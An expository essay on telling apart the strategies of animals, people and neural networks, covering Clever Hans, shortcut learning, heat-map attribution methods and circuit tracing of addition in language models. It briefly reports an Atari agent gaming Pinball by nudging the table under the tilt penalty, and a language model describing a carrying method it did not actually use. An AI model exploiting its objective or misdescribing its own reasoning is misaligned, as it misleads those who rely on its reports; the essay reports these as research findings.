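# Comparing the strategies of machines, people and animals through explanation methods and behaviour

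## Why equal accuracy can hide different strategies

Two systems can score equally well on a task and solve it in different ways. Psychologists have known this from work with animals for more than a century, and the same problem now arises with artificial neural networks, which match or beat people on many tests. The difference matters to anyone who wants to treat a network as a model of human thought, and to anyone who plans to use one in a hospital or a car, where a method that worked on the test may fail.

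In *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on a study of image sorting in macaques, Wang (2026) gives the example of an experimenter who rewards a learner for putting a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The learner may be sorting birds from fish, fliers from swimmers, or pink animals from grey ones, and any of these rules will earn every reward as long as the pictures show only flamingos and tunas. If the experimenter then shows a penguin, a learner that sorts birds from fish will put it with the flamingo, while one that sorts fliers from swimmers will put it with the tuna.

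One picture of a penguin is not enough to identify the rule a learner is using. A learner that groups the penguin with the flamingo might be going by feathers or by legs, and the experimenter would need more pictures to rule those out. New cases can eliminate candidate rules, but they don't prove that the remaining one is correct.

### Clever Hans

The standard example of how to do this well is the investigation of Hans, a Berlin horse who in 1904 answered questions in arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. Fraud seemed unlikely because his owner, Mr. von Osten, charged no fee, and Hans would answer other people when von Osten was away. In September a commission of thirteen men watched the horse and found no tricks and none of the signals that trainers knew. Many people concluded from this that Hans could think.

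Carl Stumpf, a professor at the University of Berlin, then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments between 13 October and 29 November. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) reasoned that a horse that can read and calculate should give the right answer even when nobody present knows it. He showed Hans number cards that no person could see, and alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the number, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or upset horse. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

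Hans failed nearly every time, so he had to be getting something from the questioner. Pfungst planned to test the senses one by one and started with sight, using blinders. The first pair was too small, and Hans kept straining to see around them. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those doubtful trials right, and von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual signs. Larger blinders gave a clear result.

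| Test | Right answers with help available | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 (questioner knew the number) | 8% of 49 (questioner did not) |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 (questioner knew its place) | 0 of 12 (questioner did not) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 (questioners knew the sum) | 3 of 31 (questioners did not) |
| Tapping a number, with large blinders | 89% of 56 (questioner in sight) | 6% of 35 (questioner out of sight) |

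Hans was watching the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up and he stopped. The jerk was so small that expert observers had missed it for months. Pfungst tried to confirm the order of events with pairs of stop-watches. For himself and one other questioner, the head usually moved first. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the timings were inconsistent, and in one series of eight trials the horse was timed as moving first every time.

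Pfungst settled the matter by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. Earlier tests without the cue had shown that Hans needed it, and these wrong answers showed that the cue controlled his tapping whatever the question was.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell presents this as a model for her own field in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. She complains that studies of AI systems nearly always report accuracy but seldom test for other strategies that would produce the same accuracy. In psychology too, Beran (2012) found in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many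 animal studies were still passing peer review without controls for accidental cues.

Controls do not always settle a dispute quickly. Mitchell describes one that began in 2007, when researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they varied which scenes included the bouncing, the babies chose the puppet from the scenes that had it. In 2015 the original study's first author replied that the new scenes might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper, which leaves little evidence of the effect both sides were trying to explain.

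### What counts as a strategy

A system's strategy consists of the features it relies on and the steps it uses to turn them into an answer. Hans relied on the position of the questioner's head, and his steps were to start tapping when the head went down and stop when it came up.

This idea fits into a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can study anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to current AI systems. Marr illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds, which suits shopping because the order in which the goods are rung up should not change the bill. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and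 what it does with them, for example adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum passes 9. The implementation level concerns the wires and transistors.

Strategy belongs at the algorithmic level, between the record of inputs and outputs and the physical hardware, and neither of these determines it. A record of correct answers, however long, covers only some of the possible inputs, so it is compatible with more than one function (a complete pairing of inputs with outputs). Many algorithms can compute the same function, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware. The levels still constrain each other. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that the algorithm depends on both the problem and the hardware that runs it. Brains and computer chips are very different hardware, which is some reason to expect different algorithms even where the problem is the same.

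It follows that two systems with equal scores can differ in either of two ways, and they call for different evidence.

Two systems with equal accuracy may compute different functions that happen to agree on the test cases. Clever Hans and a competent schoolchild differ in this way, as do the two learners with the flamingo and the tuna. When the functions differ, someone with enough ingenuity can find a new case on which the two systems give different answers.

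Two systems may also compute the same function by different steps. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, divides the rest into items that belong before it and items that belong after it, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort sorts short sections of the list and then merges them into longer ones. Both return the same sorted list for every input, so we cannot tell them apart by their outputs, whichever lists we test.

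Other measurements might distinguish two sorting algorithms that produce the same output. On a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, a simple Quicksort that always uses the first item as its pivot makes 499,500 comparisons, whereas Mergesort makes fewer than 10,000, so timing them could show which was running. Making some comparisons go wrong at random would also help. Quicksort compares every other item with its first pivot, so misplaced items would collect next to that pivot, while Mergesort's mistakes would be more spread out. One could also disable part of the algorithm and see what fails.

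Psychologists have long used response times in this way. The method is less useful for networks, because a standard image classifier performs the same number of operations on every picture. Ku and colleagues include reaction times among the algorithmic-level methods for studying people, but for AI systems they list systematic errors, similarity judgments and hidden associations instead.

An investigator rarely knows which kind of difference she is dealing with. Two systems that have agreed on every case so far may compute the same function, or they may differ on a case she has not thought of yet, such as the penguin.

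### Shortcuts and the training distribution

Most of the machines in these comparisons are artificial neural networks, large collections of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. An image-classifying network takes a picture's pixel values and gives a score to each label, such as "dog" or "car", on a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, often more than a million, and adjust the weights step by step so that the right label scores higher.

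A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it, and writes text by adding one predicted token after another. ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models that were given further training. In both kinds of system, engineers choose the training goal and the examples, but training produces the strategy without anyone writing it down.

A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of cases it learned from. Engineers usually split their data at random, train the system on one part and test it on the other, so the test cases are new but come from the same distribution. Cases unlike the training distribution are called out-of-distribution.

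In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing on pictures in which position no longer indicated the shape. It had learned to use position and had learned nothing useful about shape. Counting white pixels could also have separated the two classes, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all give right answers on pictures from the original distribution, so the usual kind of test, which uses such pictures, cannot show which rule a network has learned.

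A shortcut is a feature, like position in this experiment, that gives right answers on the usual test cases but is not what the task was meant to test. The definition depends on somebody's intention. People expect the answer to be based on shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as more correct than position. The network's design also affects which features it can use. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, could not easily have used position here.

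Real data offer many chances to score well with an unintended strategy. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognised cows well until the cows stood somewhere other than grass, and a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The system had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. Researchers now often call results like these Clever Hans effects.

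Animals also use shortcuts. In one story, rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls, despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. Comparative psychologists guard against such mistakes with Morgan's Canon, Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues propose a similar rule for machines, that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would explain the result. This is a sensible starting assumption but not a finding, so a claim that some system uses a shortcut needs its own test, just as Pfungst's did.

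### Performance and competence

Researchers can see a shared strategy where there is none, but they can also miss one that exists. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is meant to measure. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the verb. Someone who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses probably knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

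Firestone argues that machines and people work under different constraints, which alone could make them behave differently even if their competence were similar. Human vision is sharp only in the centre of the gaze, while a network may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere. A network must often choose from a fixed list of labels, but a person could say anything. A strange error by a machine may therefore come from either a strange strategy or the conditions of the test.

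His remedy is to repeat the comparison under fairer conditions. Experimenters can put human-like limits on the machine, put machine-like limits on the people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Developmental and comparative psychologists already work like this, and their results can weaken or strengthen the case for a real difference. Babies drop their toys as if they did not understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so the dropping probably reflects poor motor control. Chimpanzees raised among people do not speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made the difference between the species seem more real.

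Without the second example, any failure could be excused as a performance problem. A constraint is a useful explanation for a failure when the experimenter can identify it, remove it and repeat the test. The same caution applies to language models, because a wrong answer may be due to the wording of the question or the method of scoring, as Ku and colleagues point out.

People use shortcuts too, so a fair test has to measure how they perform rather than assume they give the ideal answer. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other animals and machines against an inflated picture of what people can do.

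### The kinds of evidence

Pfungst could study the horse only through its behaviour. Researchers with access to a network's weights can also examine how it works internally. Some draw attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, often shown as a heat map over the image. Others try to trace circuits, sets of components that are thought to carry out a particular computation. Neuroscientists compare a network's internal activity with recordings from brains. The weights of many leading commercial models are secret, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour.

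Behaviour includes the explanations that people and language models give when asked how they reached an answer, although these may not match the process that produced it. It also includes errors, since people, animals and machines with equal scores may fail on the same cases or on quite different ones. Finally, it includes responses to out-of-distribution cases, which an experimenter chooses because two candidate strategies would treat them differently.

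## Heat maps that show which parts of an input a model used

An image classifier combines evidence from tens of thousands of pixels to label a picture "horse". An attribution map divides the credit for that label among the pixels, so a bright patch over the horse's head means that the pixels there contributed a lot to the "horse" score.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

There are many ways to divide the credit. One of the best known is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it gets from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and, in the commonest design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. LRP starts from the finished score and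 works back down. Each unit splits its share of the score, its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the upper layer, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* in the lower layer to *j*, usually the value of *i* times the weight between them. The fraction is *i*'s share of the total contribution to *j*. These shares add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the scores of the pixels add up to the score of the label.

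For example, a network might have two inputs, with values 2 and 1, and two hidden units, A and B. Unit A adds the first input to twice the second, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. Unit B adds the first input to four times the second, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. The output is twice A plus B, or 8 + 6 = 14. Working backwards from the output, A gets a relevance of 8 and B gets 6. The two inputs contributed equally to A, so its 8 splits into 4 and 4. They contributed 2 and 4 to B, so its 6 splits into 2 and 4.

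| Relevance | To the first input | To the second input |
|---|---|---|
| From A: 8 | 4 | 4 |
| From B: 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Total: 14 | 6 | 8 |

An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In this network, the output changes by 3 per unit change in the first input and by 8 per unit change in the second. Sensitivity analysis does not measure how much each input contributed to the 14, so the two methods can produce quite different maps.

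When some weights are negative, different rules can divide the same relevance differently. Suppose one input raises a hidden unit's value by 3, another lowers it by 1, and the unit's relevance is 2. The basic rule assigns the inputs 3 and −1. A common variant counts only the increases and assigns the inputs 2 and 0. Both divisions add up to 2, so we can't use conservation of the total to determine which is right.

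### The horse classifier and the copyright mark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises the local patterns in several sections of a picture and weighs the summaries. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. The network had an average precision of 81.6 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

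The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted mostly the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright mark. Researchers had used these pictures for almost a decade without noticing the mark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled the picture a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Pfungst had tested Clever Hans in much the same way, first removing the cue and then giving it at a wrong answer.

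The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In Pinball, the heat maps did not highlight the flippers, which are meant to keep the ball in play. The network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a switch that gave points. The nudges were gentle enough to avoid the game's penalty for tilting, but a real pinball machine would probably have stopped the game.

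In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The team saved a copy of the network after each of 200 rounds of training, gave every copy the same frames and measured how much relevance fell on each object. Over six training runs, relevance grew first on the ball, then on the paddle and, after roughly 40 rounds, on the edges of the wall. Good players dig a tunnel there so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks. Sensitivity analysis of the same networks showed no change at the tunnel. After losing a ball, the trained network sometimes got stuck pressing "right" with the paddle already at the edge and never launched the next ball, so the maps alone could overstate how well it understands the game.

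### Sorting thousands of maps

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and people tend to look for faults they already expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to automate part of the search. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a table of similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates that some groups are well separated, and a person then inspects those groups.

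SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horse pictures into four groups. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright mark in the other two, one with upright pictures and one with wide pictures. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the team had missed when they checked its maps by eye. The network needed square pictures, so the engineers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence. Its output changed strongly when the team padded the pictures differently.

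SpRAy groups similar patterns of relevance, so it can separate two strategies only if they use different parts of the picture. It would put two classifiers that use the same pixels in different ways into the same group.

### Models that learn without labels

Many current systems start from a general-purpose model trained on a large collection of images without category labels. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and images it treats as similar get similar lists. Other engineers then train small classifiers on those lists for their own tasks, and each classifier can inherit the first model's faults.

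In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults with an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. This method divides the similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each image.

They first examined PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. A classifier built on it separated chest X-rays with and without COVID-19 with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 88.6%. It was right about every scan from a large older archive, which contained no COVID-19 cases. On the other source of scans, a smaller and more varied collection, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly identified COVID-19 in 40% of the scans without it. The 40% is a rough figure because the test set had only 25 such scans, but a rate anywhere near that would make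 the classifier unusable in a hospital. The maps suggested that the errors arose because PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar on the basis of the writing on both.

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested general-purpose models and D2Neighbors, a simple fault detector that compares photographs of factory products with photographs of good ones. In each case the maps suggested a weakness, and the team changed the test to see whether it affected the results. The table shows accuracy for every model except D2Neighbors, for which it shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed faults and false alarms.

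| Model and task | Usual test | Changed test | Changed test after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, kinds of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% (a logo on every picture) | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, kinds of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% (only pictures with people) | none reported |
| Barlow Twins, kinds of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% (only pictures with people) | none reported |
| D2Neighbors, factory faults | 0.92 | 0.80 (smoother resizing of pictures) | 0.93 |

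Each model's training helps explain these results. CLIP learns to match pictures to captions, which rewards it for reading any text in the picture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two altered crops of one picture. A person in the middle is often enough to make the match, so these two models responded to the people and largely ignored the fish. Logos hardly affected either model. The faults therefore came from the training method as well as the pictures, and a larger collection of pictures might not remove them.

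D2Neighbors relied partly on very fine detail, which the smoother resizing removed, so its share of missed faults rose from 4% to 26% even though the new pictures were of better quality. Blurring the pictures before they reached the detector fixed most of this problem. For CLIP, the team removed the early-layer features that responded most to text.

### Comparing networks' maps with people's

In all these cases the researchers judged for themselves what a sensible map looks like. A direct comparison with people needs maps made by people. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected such maps with an online game called ClickMe. The player sees a labelled picture and paints over the most informative parts. A network sees only the painted parts and tries to name the object within seven seconds, and the player gets more points the sooner the network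 succeeds. In total, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. They usually painted the faces of animals and the distinctive parts of objects, such as wheels and cockpits.

The maps correlated strongly with those from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both players were human. This eases the concern that players learned what helped the network instead of what helps people. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which used Clicktionary, had already found that people and networks relied on different parts of the picture.

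A player's idea of what is informative may also differ from what people use. To check this, Linsley and colleagues showed other people partly hidden pictures and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. Participants reached their best performance once they could see 40% of the region that players had marked, which was 6% of the pixels. Another group, shown the regions that draw people's attention when they have no task, needed the whole picture to reach its best performance. So the marked regions are enough for fast recognition, although people may use other parts too.

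Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these human maps with maps from 84 networks. They made the networks' maps by sensitivity analysis and measured how similarly the human and network maps ranked the parts of each picture. They then divided this score by the agreement between two halves of the group of human players, so 100% would mean a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. The best network, DenseNet121, reached 38%.

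Among the more accurate networks, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate one, ConvNeXt, labelled 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but its maps had only 22% agreement with people's. BagNet33 had the same agreement with an accuracy of only 63%. Fel and colleagues also tested a single average human map, which mostly reflects people's preference for the centre, on every picture. Only half of the networks agreed with people more than this map did.

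*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found the same pattern after shrinking the networks' maps 16-fold, so it does not come from speckle in the maps. Fel and colleagues suggest that the accurate networks may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, but they also consider the possibility that some have become better than people at the task and have less reason to resemble them. The pattern therefore does not prove that the accurate networks use worse evidence.

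They then trained four networks to agree with the human maps by penalizing any difference between a network's map and the players', a method they call the neural harmonizer. One was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how to combine them. Its agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks also improved on both measures, while the fourth gained agreement but hardly any accuracy.

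The networks were trained to agree with people, so their better agreement is only weak evidence that they now solve the task as people do. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which 199 people and the networks looked for animals in pictures that showed between 1% and 100% of the important parts. As more of these parts became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although it had not been trained on this task. An ordinary transformer needed to see more of them. This result makes it more likely that harmonizing changed what the network used as well as how its maps looked. However, the network and people could still combine the visible parts in different ways, even if their accuracy rises at the same rate.

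Researchers still use the ClickMe comparison for new models, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). The comparison measures how closely a network's map agrees with a human one, so its validity depends on whether the network's map accurately shows which parts of the input the network used.

### Whether the maps depend on the model

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the top layer. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some methods, including plain sensitivity maps, passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which produces unusually crisp maps, hardly changed when the upper layers became random, because it mostly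 traced the edges of objects. Someone who saw a neatly outlined bird in one of those maps could have wrongly concluded that the network recognised birds.

A user who agrees with a heat map is judging whether the highlighted parts would be good evidence for a person. A map can pass that test without reflecting what the network used, so the user's agreement does not show that the model is sound. The harmonizer shows that engineers can even train a network to produce maps that people find reasonable.

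In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) returned to the copyright mark with a controlled experiment, which the horse pictures had not allowed. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent mark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was no help. In the third, there was no mark. The networks from the first condition used the shortcut. On a measure where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, they scored 92 on pictures like their training set but 79 when the mark no longer separated cats from dogs.

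Clark and colleagues then made maps with five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, and measured how much importance fell on the area of the mark. When the picture contained the mark, each pixel in that area got about twice the average importance, whichever networks they tested. The presence of a mark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the mark had been a shortcut or useless in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-finding filter, which has no access to any network, gave similar maps.

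A useless mark can deserve some importance, because a network may need to detect it to correct for the way it brightens the picture. But this cannot explain why networks that had never seen a mark in training gave it more importance than the others did. Clark and colleagues also trained new networks with the colour coding reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. These networks were about as accurate as the first ones. One variant of LRP now gave the mark less importance than the same area without it, and the other still gave it more.

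These results are strong evidence against inferring a shortcut directly from a heat map. However, they come from one type of network with the methods at their standard settings, and Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of each score, which discards some of the information LRP provides. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' study, the neural network's map did not highlight the copyright mark, so a conspicuous mark does not always receive high relevance scores. The contrast with the other classifier is still hard to interpret, because the team used different LRP rules for the two.

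*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves a mathematical limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on some baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both. For flexible models such as neural networks, any method with both properties can do no better than guessing at questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

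For example, if a model has a single input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the present input, completeness requires that input's score to be 1. The score is 1 whether increasing the input a little more would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### From a map to an experiment

Defenders of attribution can accept much of this, because their best results never depended on maps alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible change to a picture, and a map suggests which changes to try first. Nobody had thought of cutting the corner off a horse picture until the maps led them to suspect that the model was using a mark there. They confirmed this by removing and adding the mark. Kauffmann and colleagues tested their suspicions in the same way, with logos and resized pictures, and their repairs are further evidence that they had found the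 right features.

This defends those findings well, but the method in general less well. If maps mostly highlight whatever stands out, they will lead researchers to conspicuous shortcuts and away from faint ones, and the experiments will not reveal faults that no map suggested. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once a question is specific enough, running the model on many altered inputs can answer it better than an attribution method. Those experiments need care too, because an edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the edit itself could then disrupt the model's output.

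Even a heat map that correctly identifies which parts of an input a model used doesn't show how the model used them. If a map highlights a horse's whole body, the network could be using the animal's outline or the texture of its coat. Distinguishing between the two requires pictures in which shape and texture conflict.

The small network from earlier can illustrate the same problem. Suppose it had a third hidden unit that cancels the output when the first input is more than three times the second, and otherwise stays at zero. For inputs of 2 and 1, the unit stays at zero, so it gets no relevance and the map is still 6 and 8. For inputs of 4 and 1, it would cancel the output. No map of the first case could reveal the unit, so a researcher would have to try other inputs or trace the circuit unit by unit to find it.

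## Tracing the computation inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the computation inside real networks. They look for the circuit, or set of components, that produces a particular behaviour and try to work out its algorithm. Their explanation has to specify the steps and where in the network each one happens. Addition is a convenient test case because most people know a method for it and the right answers are undisputed.

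### Swapping activations

The school method adds 36 and 59 one column at a time. The last digits, 6 and 9, make 15, so we write down 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, and the answer is 95. The carry is a variable of this algorithm, a value it computes on the way to the answer.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network adds like this and that a certain group of units holds the carry. She runs the network on 32 + 51, which needs no carry, and saves the units' activations, the values they pass on. She then runs it on 36 + 59, replacing the same units' activations with the saved ones. If she is right, the network should add 3 and 5 without the carry and answer 85. This is wrong for both sums, so the network is unlikely to give it by accident. Pfungst's best evidence was similar, since he got Hans to tap 20 when the answer was 13. The researcher repeats the swap with many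 pairs of sums and counts how often her algorithm predicts the output.

Researchers who have no algorithm in mind can use swaps to find out which components matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as three runs. The first uses an ordinary input, and the second uses an altered input that lacks the information needed for the task. In the third, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other. If the altered activation makes the ordinary run fail, the component was necessary for the answer. If the ordinary activation brings back the right answer in the altered run, the component was enough to restore it. Neither result shows what the component computes. Testing that requires a more specific prediction, like the 85.

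### How people add

Psychologists cannot swap activations between two sums in a person's head, so most of what they know about human addition comes from timing people, studying their mistakes and asking them what they did. In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, Groen and Parkman (1972) found that the time first-graders took to add two digits depended mainly on the smaller digit, which suggested that the children counted up from the larger one. *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (Siegler, 1987) later showed that children switch between several methods, including recall and guessing. Averaging the times across methods had made it look as if the children always counted up.

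Adults recall most single-digit sums from memory. For bigger sums, they often avoid the column method when they have no paper, and may instead turn 36 + 59 into 36 + 60 − 1, or add 30 and 50 first and then 6 and 9. They are slower and make more mistakes when a sum needs a carry. When they check a given answer, they reject a wildly wrong total faster than a nearly right one, which suggests that they estimate the total as well as calculate it. The column method is therefore only one of the ways people add, and a network that never carries could still resemble a person in other respects.

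### Addition in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and swapped in activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. A component mattered if the swap made the second prompt's answer, 38, more likely and the first prompt's answer, 158, less likely. They found that a few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer.

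When the team kept this circuit and replaced all other activations with averages, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance. This kind of score, often called "faithfulness", measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's output. A circuit can score highly even if people misunderstand how it works.

The circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer in that half of the network, roughly 1.5% of each layer, and many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. No single neuron could work out 158, but many raised its score a little, and together they gave it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

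To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems that heuristic covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. A partial drop makes sense if the model uses several heuristics for each problem. The problems the model got wrong had more of these neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few heuristics applied. On the failed problems, the neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer.

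Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method. They studied three models, including two from the earlier study, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered between 77% and 98% of them correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number *a* approximately by these values:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

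Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats after *T* steps. Adding the straight line for *a* itself stretches a circle into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Moving 9 steps on from position 6 passes 0 and ends at position 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The circle with period 2 shows whether a number is odd, and the circle with period 100 gives its approximate size. A model that turns all the circles in this way can find the sum without carrying.

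Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in a model called GPT-J by changing the first number of a sum and then restoring only a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for restoring the complete original activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. GPT-J's middle layers combined the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and later layers converted it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that performs the rotation, so the evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the helices.

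In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute network with more interpretable parts, followed the influence of each part on the next, and checked the main steps by suppressing or boosting the corresponding activity in the real model. They found two parallel paths. One used the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a total roughly in the low nineties. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total must end in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the last digit together give 95.

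When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They had found no such steps in the circuit. They suggested that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately during training.

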